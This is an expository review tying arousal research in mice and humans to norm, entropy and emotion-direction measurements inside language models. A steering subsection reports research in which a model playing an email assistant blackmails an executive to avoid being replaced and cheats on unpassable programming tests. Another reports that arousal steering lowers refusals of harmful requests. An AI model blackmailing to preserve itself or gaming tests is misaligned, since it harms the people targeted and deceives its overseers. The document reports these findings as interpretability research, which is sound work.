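Adrenaline affects much more than the heart, and people usually know they have been injected. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by controlling the heartbeat of mice with light. They used a virus to make heart muscle cells produce a light-sensitive protein, then fitted each mouse with a small vest that shone orange light through its chest. The light drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second at a time, with pauses of a second and a half. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein.

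The fast heartbeat did not seem unpleasant in itself. When it occurred on only one side of a box, the mice spent equal time on both sides. They also moved normally. But in a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, the same mice stayed out of the exposed arms more than control mice did. They also avoided the middle of an open arena.

In the clearest test, thirsty mice had learned to press a lever for water, and those with a fast heartbeat pressed it as often as control mice did. The researchers then replaced the water with a mild shock on 10% of presses. Control mice carried on almost as before, but mice with a fast heartbeat slowed down, and three of the eight stopped before finishing. Control mice cut back only when the risk of a shock rose to 30%. Pacing the heart at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range for a mouse, had no effect in the maze or the arena.

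Hsueh and colleagues then looked for the brain region where the signal from the heart affects behaviour. The fast heartbeat increased activity in several regions, including the posterior insula, part of the cortex that processes signals from the organs. When the researchers suppressed activity there during the lever task, all six mice completed it despite the shocks, compared with one of six in the control group. The mice still pressed more slowly than they did without shocks. Suppressing the medial prefrontal cortex made no difference. Suppressing the insula in mice with a normal heartbeat didn't make them bolder, so the suppression probably blocked the effect of the fast heartbeat rather than calming the animals directly.

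This is much better causal evidence than the adrenaline studies. The same change in heart rate affected behaviour in risky situations but not in safe ones, which supports the idea that the brain combines a bodily signal with context. It does not show that the signal is neutral between emotions, because every situation in which the heartbeat mattered involved danger. Hsueh and colleagues did not test whether a fast heartbeat also increases aggression towards an intruder or excitement about food. A heart signal that specifically meant "threat" could produce the same results if it was too weak to affect behaviour in a safe place. Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023), in *Cardiac optogenetics*, also call the pacing "a rather coarse manipulation" of the heart. And mice can't say what they feel, so the experiment can't show whether they were anxious in the way a person is.

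### Explanations that people make up

People can say what they feel and why, but they may be wrong about why. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

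Another of their examples involves arousal. Nisbett and Schachter had given people a sugar pill before a series of electric shocks and told some of them that it would cause palpitations and trembling. These people could blame the pill for symptoms caused by the shocks, and they tolerated about four times as much current as the others. When the researchers later asked them why, only three of the 12 said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. A typical participant said that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to electric shocks.

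Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the processes that produce their behaviour. When asked for a reason, they give one that sounds likely, based on what they believe usually causes such behaviour. The evidence is that outsiders who only read a description of the experiment gave much the same reasons as the participants. When a participant is right, it may be because the common-sense explanation happens to be right.

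They accepted that people usually know their own sensations and emotions better than an observer does, and denied only that people have the same access to the causes. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) added that people report their thoughts much more reliably while thinking them than when answering "why" questions later. So a person who says "my heart is racing because of that questionnaire" is probably right about their heart but could be guessing about the cause.

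Naming an emotion often involves a claim about its cause. Someone who calls a racing heart "anger at the questionnaire" is saying that the questionnaire caused it. If people infer the cause from their situation, a misleading situation could lead them to a wrong label that feels no different from a correct one.

### A signal and a label

These experiments suggest a model with two parts. A nonspecific signal tells the system that something is happening, and perhaps how much. The system then uses the context to infer what it is. Let $K$ be the kind of emotion, $A$ the arousal signal and $C$ the context. In its strict form, the model says that among aroused states

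$$I(K; A \mid C) = 0.$$

Once the context is known, the arousal provides no further information about which emotion is present. Four predictions follow.

1. Changing only the context should change the label. Schachter and Singer's students did this to some extent in their behaviour, but hardly at all in their ratings.
2. With no useful context, people should notice the signal but struggle to name it. Marañón's "as if" reports are the best example.
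3. A stronger signal should make people better at noticing that something has changed, but no better at saying what.
4. An outsider who knows only the context should be able to guess the label about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Wilson found this for reasons, but nobody in these experiments tested it properly for emotions.

The third and fourth predictions are easiest to test in a system where a researcher can set the signal exactly and knows the right answer. For example, a researcher can add a concept to a language model's activations and record when the model names the wrong one. A fair test also has to separate this account from Maslach's alternative, in which an unexplained signal pushes the label in one direction whatever the context. Both accounts predict wrong labels, but the errors should change with the context if the labels come from context, while the same few errors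 should recur if the signal has its own bias.

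## Single-number measurements inside neural networks

Researchers can read the internal state of a neural network exactly, which they cannot do with a frightened person. The two simplest single-number measurements are the norm of an activation vector and the entropy of the model's output. Engineers use the norm to flag inputs unlike the training data, and the entropy to flag answers that are probably wrong.

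### Length without direction

The norm gives only a vector's length, so (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) all have norm 5. Suppose the first entry measured how strongly a text concerned fear and the second how strongly it concerned anger. Then (3, 4) would mean slightly more anger than fear, (4, 3) slightly more fear than anger, and (5, 0) fear alone, but the three could not be told apart by their norm alone. The problem is much worse in a real network, where a residual stream vector with 4,096 entries can still vary in 4,095 independent ways when its norm is fixed.

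The norm can also change for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the entries of the activation vector vary more at the first token of a text than at most others. A short text would therefore tend to have a higher average norm than a long one, because the first token has more weight in the average.

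### What normalisation removes

In model families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the method that rescales the residual stream before each layer is *root-mean-square normalisation*, or RMSNorm, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2} = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}.$$

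Here $d$ is the number of entries, $\gamma$ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If all the weights are 1, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13), while (4, 3) becomes (1.13, 0.85). The operation keeps the direction and discards the size. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed the method and hypothesized that LayerNorm, an older version, worked well because it ignored scale, not because it also subtracted the average of the entries.

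A layer therefore can't measure the overall size of the stream directly, but adding the same vector turns a long stream less than a short one. Suppose the stream is either (3, 4) or (6, 8). The layer receives the same input in both cases, so it adds the same vector, say (4, −3). The shorter stream goes from (3, 4) to (7, 1), a turn of 45 degrees, and the longer one goes from (6, 8) to (10, 5), a turn of about 27 degrees. The direction that the next layer receives now depends on the stream's original size. In principle, a network could estimate the stream's norm this way, by adding a known vector and measuring how far the stream turned.

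A larger dose of adrenaline affects the heart directly, because receptors there respond to its concentration in the blood. Doubling the residual stream, by contrast, leaves the next layer's input unchanged and only makes the stream's direction harder to change, so in that respect a large norm resembles inertia more than arousal.

At the output, the model also normalises the final vector, then converts it into one score per token (a *logit*) and turns the logits into probabilities. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that normalisation discards the norm, and that the conversion to probabilities discards any constant added to all the logits. If the final vector doubled in length, the next-token probabilities and their entropy would stay the same. So an observer inside the network has access to the last-layer norm, which can't be recovered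 from the probabilities, though that doesn't make the norm useful.

Baroni and colleagues have some evidence that GPT-2 doesn't much need the varying divisor used in normalisation. They replaced it with a fixed number in one normalisation step after another while continuing to train the model, and added a penalty that encouraged the activations at most positions to have a similar spread. On ordinary web text, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of the largest GPT-2 model was only about 0.03 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long with normalisation intact.

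### Unfamiliar images

Most research on the norm as a detector concerns image classifiers. It usually measures the *feature norm*, the length of the activation vector just before the output layer. Many classifiers don't rescale this vector, so a longer one pushes the class scores further apart and the classifier looks more confident. Some earlier work found that unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter vectors.

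*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested the feature norm on photographs of pills and metal nuts with unfamiliar marks. Some marks were similar in colour to the part of the image that the classifier relied on, and others were different. The paper measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance.

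| Detector | Pill, similar colour | Pill, different colour | Nut, similar colour | Nut, different colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature norm | 66.0% | 62.5% | 85.2% | 68.8% |
| Distance to nearest known examples | 78.0% | 71.3% | 83.2% | 78.8% |

The norm does help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. If its values were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a score of 85.2% would let an observer sort the images correctly about 77% of the time, about as well as the plain average in the ten-channel example. But its performance on the nuts fell by 16 points when the marks changed colour, and a low or high norm would not show what the mark was. Comparing whole vectors with known examples was more dependable and did better in three of the four conditions.

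Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that unfamiliar images do not generally have smaller norms. They studied a common detector that measures how far an image's features $\phi$ lie from the centre $\mu_c$ of the nearest known class $c$:

$$D = \min_c\, (\phi - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much features normally vary in each direction, and a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little. The method assumes that this variation is the same for every class. In several strong classifiers, it differs between classes, and the length of the feature vectors varies widely both between and within classes. Images with long feature vectors got high strangeness scores whether or not they were strange, and unfamiliar images with short vectors went undetected. Plain black images often went undetected too, because they contain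 so little that they produce weak activations.

With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, one such classifier also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. Müller and Hein then rescaled every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance. This consistently improved detection across 44 classifiers, the best of which accepted 18.4% of the unfamiliar images.

Classes differ in their usual norm, much as people differ in their resting pulse, and a detector that doesn't account for this wrongly flags values that are high but normal for their class. Müller and Hein solved this by discarding the norm altogether, which suggests that for these classifiers most of the useful information was in the direction. None of the experiments involved language models, where repeated rescaling could make the norm more or less informative than it is in these classifiers.

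### Entropy as a warning of errors

The entropy of the next-token probabilities reflects uncertainty about both wording and facts. A model might split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", even though both give the same answer. To avoid counting such differences in wording, researchers compute *semantic entropy* by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy over the groups.

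Semantic entropy works well on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that mostly have one right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) compared questions in pairs. In 91% of pairs, Google's Gemma 3-12B gave less probability to the right answer on the question with higher entropy.

Averaging over tokens can do much worse. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports AUROC scores between 41.1% and 49.7% for detecting false statements from token entropy and similar confidence scores, which is no better than guessing. Its own detector, which follows the hidden activations through the layers, reached 98.4% with Mistral-7B. The size of this gap depends a lot on which single number a researcher picks. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined all their output-side information into one strong detector. Adding the hidden activations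 then raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. So hidden activations can be an excellent detector on their own and still add little to a good set of output measurements.

If a model gives the same answer five times out of five, the semantic entropy is zero even when the answer is wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. It proposes working directly from the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Logits of (2, 1) and (12, 11) give identical probabilities, but their overall level might still help show how well the model has learned the subject.

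*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compared semantic energy and semantic entropy on Qwen3-14B. Its measure is 0 for a score that rejects answers at random and 1 for a score that rejects every wrong answer first. On TriviaQA, semantic energy reached 0.754 and semantic entropy 0.641. On AmbigQA, where many questions have more than one plausible answer, both did worse, and semantic entropy (0.421) did better than semantic energy (0.392).

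### Not knowing, and having many good answers

Entropy is high when a model doesn't know the answer, and also when a question has several good answers. Statisticians call lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty, and variation that would remain even with perfect knowledge *aleatoric* uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues define both by comparing the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with the correct distribution, $p^*$:

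$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \log_2 p_i}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \log_2 \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Two questions illustrate what entropy can't distinguish. The question of where Marie Curie was born has one right answer, Poland. The question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" has three, and Tomov and colleagues estimated a correct distribution of 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen from how often Wikipedia mentions each. The model's answers in this table are invented.

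| Question and model's answers | Entropy of the answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie: Poland 36%, France 35%, Russia 29% | 1.58 bits | 0 | 1.47 bits |
| Fire triangle: heat 35%, fuel 36%, oxygen 29% | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| Curie: Poland 98%, France 1%, Russia 1% | 0.16 bits | 0 | 0.03 bits |
| Curie: France 98%, Poland 1%, Russia 1% | 0.16 bits | 0 | 6.64 bits |

The first two models have equal entropies, though the first is guessing and the second has the distribution exactly right. Entropy is also equal for the last two models, though one is right and the other is confidently wrong.

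Tomov and colleagues prove that the same is true of any measure calculated from the model's probabilities alone. The correct distribution might be identical to the model's, in which case the model lacks no knowledge, or it might put all its probability on the answer the model rates least likely. No such measure can rule out either case. Entropy is more informative when there is only one right answer, because high entropy then means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one. Low entropy is a weaker guarantee, but it usually indicates knowledge in a model that is accurate on average, since such a model can't often be confidently wrong.

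They then tested this on real questions. The table shows how often semantic entropy correctly ranked a pair of questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.50 is chance. MAQA questions have several valid answers, while AmbigQA includes both questions with one valid answer and questions with several.

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
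| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Probes on the models' hidden activations did not solve the problem. They scored between 0.57 and 0.65 on MAQA, a little better than semantic entropy. Using thousands of numbers instead of one doesn't help if a probe can't extract the distinction from them. However, MAQA has only 468 questions, and a larger set might have produced better probes.

The standard is also demanding. A model that answers "oxygen" 98% of the time is nearly always right about the fire triangle, but it has over 3 bits of epistemic uncertainty by this definition because it doesn't match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Some of the drop in the table may come from penalising models for this kind of mismatch.

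Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid this by accepting any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one with a crucial detail missing. An example of the second kind is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that spreads its probability evenly over $N$ valid answers has an entropy of $\log_2 N$ bits, so 16 valid answers give 4 bits even though all of them are correct. In all three models they tested, every kind of uncertainty score tracked answer quality best on the single-answer questions.

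Questions with a missing detail caused the opposite error. A model asked when "that building" was constructed should ask which building. The models mostly picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, so their entropy could be low when they had no basis for an answer. No method was best throughout. Asking a model to state its confidence worked better for questions with a missing detail, especially with larger models, but helped little when a question had many valid answers.

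### Adding a second measurement

One way to separate ambiguity from ignorance is to clarify the question and measure how much the entropy of the answer falls. The average decrease is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" There are 256 in total, but the difficulty stops rising after 21. If a model gives each answer half the time, its entropy is 1 bit. If it always says 256 when asked for the total and 21 when asked about difficulty, clarification removes all the entropy, so the whole bit came from the question's ambiguity. A model that was guessing would still vary its answers after clarification. Running the model on several versions of every question takes time, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) calls for faster methods for medical questions. Clarification also can't help with the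 fire triangle question, which is already clear.

Another approach measures ignorance by the disagreement among several models, calculated as the entropy of their averaged answers minus their average entropy. If three models each split their answers evenly between heat, fuel and oxygen, the disagreement is zero, as it should be. But if each model is certain of a different one, the disagreement is 1.58 bits even though their averaged answer is almost exactly right, so disagreement does not always measure ignorance. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, this score fell from 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.51 on MAQA.

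Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimated ambiguity directly. They trained one model to predict whether a question was ambiguous, and two others to predict errors, one for ambiguous questions and one for the rest. If $\hat a$ is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous, the combined error score is

$$\hat c = (1-\hat a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}.$$

The same entropy can then be a stronger sign of error when the question is clear than when it is ambiguous. For semantic entropy on Qwen3-14B, the score rose from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. A related method that adjusts the error score for ambiguity lowered the predicted chance of error on the Pac-Man question from 73.8% to 0.0%.

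It's less clear that ambiguity explains the improvement. When the researchers used the ambiguity labels themselves instead of estimates, the TriviaQA score was only 0.673. An estimate that scores higher than the label it is meant to predict probably also reflects something else, such as question difficulty. For these two datasets, the researchers also chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results, which they acknowledge may make the scores optimistic. The results are good evidence that entropy alone leaves out useful information, but weaker evidence about what that information is.

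### Neurons that adjust confidence

So far this section has treated the norm and entropy as measurements taken by an outside observer, but some language models also contain a mechanism that connects the two. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied *entropy neurons*, which earlier researchers had noticed in GPT-2. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer that, when active, adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Entropy neurons are in the last layer and have unusually long vectors, but these point almost entirely in directions that the output layer ignores.

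Training preserves some large weights that have no direct effect on the output but affect it indirectly through normalisation. Suppose the stream is (3, 0), where the first entry favours "Paris" over "Lyon" and the output layer ignores the second.

1. RMSNorm turns (3, 0) into (1.41, 0). If the logit for "Paris" exceeds that for "Lyon" by twice the first entry, "Paris" gets a probability of 94%, and the entropy is 0.31 bits.
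2. An entropy neuron adds (0, 4), so the stream becomes (3, 4).
3. RMSNorm turns this into (0.85, 1.13). The first entry has shrunk, although the neuron never touched it.
4. "Paris" now gets 85%, and the entropy has doubled to 0.62 bits. "Paris" is still the favourite.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing a neuron's activity at its average value, once letting the normalisation divisor change and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the effect was about the same either way. For the six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

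These neurons seem to limit the damage from confident mistakes. When a text repeats itself, GPT-2 becomes very confident that the repetition will continue. Stolfo and colleagues gave it 100-token passages followed by exact copies, and kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the copy. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Lower confidence makes correct predictions slightly worse but makes mistakes less damaging. The neuron's activation dropped when the researchers disabled the components that detect repetition, so at least one of its triggers is quite specific.

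Entropy neurons are a close functional match for Cannon's idea of arousal. An entropy neuron scales the scores of all tokens together and has little influence on which token ranks highest. Somebody who saw only its activity could tell that the neuron was lowering the model's confidence, but not whether the predicted token was "Paris" or "otherapy". The match is limited because the neuron acts at the end of the computation and can't change how earlier layers process the same token.

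Later work has narrowed what these neurons explain. Baroni and colleagues found them inactive in the versions of GPT-2 without normalisation, as the mechanism predicts. The models still worked, so entropy neurons can't be essential for ordinary text. On a broader collection of text, though, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Losing the neurons' moderating effect on confidence could cause this kind of failure. But the problem disappeared when the researchers excluded sequences with tokens that were missing from the retraining text, so unfamiliar tokens may be enough to explain it.

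Chatbot training changes how confident a model is, and entropy neurons were a plausible cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after training, with very similar weights, and concluded that they don't account for the change. But comparing weights doesn't rule out that earlier layers activate these neurons more or less often after training.

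Entropy neurons may also influence the content of a model's answers. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested models on prompts that contradict what they learned in training. Removing the entropy neurons made models more likely to copy the answer from the prompt instead of using what they had learned. The shift was small, between 2% and 6.2% in the four models reported. In Phi-1.5, however, removing the entropy neurons changed the source of answers more than removing almost any of 100 random sets of other neurons.

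## Emotion directions in language models and what the arousal axis leaves out

Researchers who study emotion in language models mainly look for one direction per emotion, rather than using the norm or the entropy. They then examine how these directions relate to each other and whether changing them changes the model's behaviour. The most detailed work concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chatbot model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025.

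### From stories to vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made a vector for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".

1. The model wrote 12 short stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all.
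2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream about two thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, this gives

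$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar{x}_j.$$

4. They removed from every vector the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral dialogues, taking enough of them to cover half of that variation.

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the vector for fear shouldn't simply be a vector for dangerous places. The vectors also respond to meaning when the wording barely changes. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain. When the dose goes from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the projection onto "terrified" rises in the later layers, although the user still sounds cheerful.

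### Fear and anger on two axes

Sofroniew and colleagues then used *principal component analysis* to find the main ways the 171 vectors differ. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, positions on the first component correlated with valence (r = 0.81) and positions on the second with arousal (r = 0.66). In some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components.

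The other 59% of the variance matters for telling fear from anger. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the two emotions on component $k$, the squared distance between their vectors is

$$\|v_{\text{fear}} - v_{\text{anger}}\|^2 = \Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \sum_{k \ge 3} \Delta_k^2.$$

The first component accounts for 26% of the total squared distance between all pairs of the 171 emotions, the second for 15% and the rest for 59%. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so they should differ less than a typical pair on the first two components. In an invented example with three components, fear is (−4, 2, 2) and anger is (−4, 2, −2). An observer who sees only the first two, valence and arousal, cannot tell them apart, but they differ by four units on the third.

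The full vectors from Claude do separate anger from fear. When the researchers sorted the emotions into ten groups by similarity, anger was in the same group as hostility and frustration, while fear's vector was close to anxiety's.

The first two components may also capture some of the difference between fear and anger. Fear and panic lie at the unpleasant end of the first, and anger lies towards the intense end of the second, so they may not share a position on either. The second component's correlation of 0.66 with people's arousal ratings means that it accounts for only about 44% of the variation in those ratings. It is an approximate arousal axis that also reflects other things, some of which could help to separate fear from anger.

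Some of the remaining 59% may reflect quirks of the stories rather than useful detail about emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the procedure on six versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 and estimated that the variation effectively occupies between about seven and eight and a half directions, far fewer than 171 but clearly more than two. In the versions without chatbot training, the first two components accounted for 44% of the variance in the smallest model and 40% in the largest. Emotions were about as easy to tell apart in the largest model as in the smallest, so a summary by valence and arousal leaves out slightly more of what distinguishes them in the largest.

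A model can also change in ways that barely show on the arousal axis. Hollowell projected the largest Gemma 2 model's activations on neutral dialogues onto the emotion vectors, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The projections that rose most included "resigned", "docile", "indifferent", "nervous", "anxious" and "uneasy". The first three are low in arousal and the last three are high, so their effects on an average arousal score would tend to cancel.

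In the same kind of comparison in Claude, training raised "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The arousal axis summarises this result well, as a general shift towards low arousal.

### Whose emotion, and for how long

The vectors come from stories that express an emotion throughout. Sofroniew and colleagues also wanted a probe to detect a character's emotion even when that emotion was irrelevant to the current sentence. They generated dialogues that opened by describing how a character felt, then trained a classifier to identify the emotion, from 15 options, using the model's activations during that character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The table shows accuracy on dialogues held back from training.

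| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

If the 15 emotions were equally common and the errors spread evenly, these accuracies would correspond to 0.6 to 2.6 of the 3.9 bits needed to identify the emotion perfectly. This looks like strong evidence that the model tracks a lasting emotional state underlying the text.

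Sofroniew and colleagues didn't trust the probe. When they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, and even those activations were weak. They suspect the probe had learned accidental patterns in the generated dialogues. The same generator produced the training and held-out dialogues, so both would have contained these patterns, and testing on the held-out dialogues could not reveal the problem.

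The original story vectors performed better on natural documents, but they track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers showed this with eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from the expected tone of the reply, such as a cheerful message about ignoring chest pains. They compared the emotion projections at the end of the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The two were almost unrelated (r = 0.11). Projections at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the message did (r = 0.59).

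They also found separate sets of directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion. Neither set was specific to the Assistant, since the model used the same directions for users, the Assistant and characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2".

A high reading on "afraid" therefore doesn't show whose fear it is, and it may vanish a sentence later. Bodily arousal, by contrast, belongs to one person and takes time to subside. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a transformer has less need for a lasting signal, because its attention mechanism can retrieve an emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant again. They also leave open the possibility that their probes missed a persistent state.

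### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the residual stream in a scenario where the model plays Alex, an email assistant. Alex learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

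Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the residual stream's usual size raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it reduced the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector eliminated blackmail, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

The same two vectors affected cheating on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and in about 70% when they added it. In one example, the model solved only the special cases in the tests, and its reasoning showed no obvious sign of desperation.

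These two vectors are a poor test of whether the *kind* of emotion matters, because desperation is unpleasant and intense while calm is pleasant and quiet. A general push towards unpleasant arousal might have done the same. Results for other emotions are more informative:

- Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain the effect.
- *Subtracting* "nervous" increased blackmail. If only arousal mattered, making the model less nervous should have worked like making it calmer, but it had the opposite effect. The model became confident and raised few moral objections.
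- Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with.

Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, but they affected this behaviour differently, so an observer who knew only the arousal level could not have predicted whether it would increase or decrease. The evidence comes from a few artificial scenarios, but it supports the idea that the directions the arousal axis leaves out affect what the model does.

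### One axis that affects both refusal and flattery

The arousal axis has its own effects. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models using short texts labeled for 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the last-token activations over its texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts to get a vector. They then asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal, and searched for the combination of principal components that best reproduced the ratings.

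In Llama, the first component alone matched valence well (r = 0.89). No single component matched arousal better than r = 0.54, though a weighted combination reached 0.87. The combined figure probably overstates the match, because several adjustable weights can fit 27 points closely. A harder test compared the axes with human ratings of 44,728 English words. The valence axis correlated with the ratings at 0.71, but the arousal axis correlated at only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak arousal result to the words appearing without context, which affects a word's intensity more than its pleasantness.

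Steering along the arousal axis nevertheless changed behaviour consistently. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama refused 86.5% of the time without steering, 93.5% with arousal lowered by 0.3 units and 59.5% with arousal raised by the same amount. On a test of how often a model agrees with a user's stated politics, the rate was 78% without steering, 61% with lower arousal and 84% with higher arousal. Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Stronger steering had larger effects, including a refusal rate of 5%, but at that strength between 29% and 71% of the outputs no longer resembled normal text.

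Higher arousal thus made the model more compliant in both senses. Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call *lexical mediation*. Refusals tend to begin with words such as "I can't", and helpful answers with words such as "Here" or "Yes". The model's output-layer vectors for these two groups of words lie in different regions of the valence–arousal plane. Steering along the plane therefore makes one group more likely, and the rest of the answer follows from how it begins.

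The evidence for the first half of this is good. Raising arousal by 0.3 lowered the probability of a refusal word at the start of the answer from 89.6% to 65.4%, a drop close in size to the fall in refusals. In another test, the researchers froze the scores of 21 tokens typical of refusal or compliance at the values they had at the start of the answer. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random tokens had no effect.

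It is less clear that steering works only through these words. With the scores frozen, lowering arousal by 0.1 still raised refusals from 26% to 44%. Steering could have changed the scores before they were frozen, so the frozen scores may have included some of its effect. Sun and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may contribute.

If the lexical account is mostly right, the arousal axis changes refusal and flattery because of overlapping vocabulary, and the model needn't enter anything like an aroused state. The results also don't fit easily with those from Claude, where adding "calm" made the model *more* sycophantic. The tests were different, and calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal, so valence could explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy is still a reason not to treat any one emotion vector as a measure of arousal.

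### A weaker arousal axis in other models

Claude's valence axis has reappeared in every close replication, but its arousal axis has been much less reliable. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. Each model wrote a set of stories, then read both sets. The table compares their results with those for Claude and for Hollowell's six Gemma 2 models. It shows how the first component correlates with human valence ratings and the second with human arousal ratings.

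| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 (six versions) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
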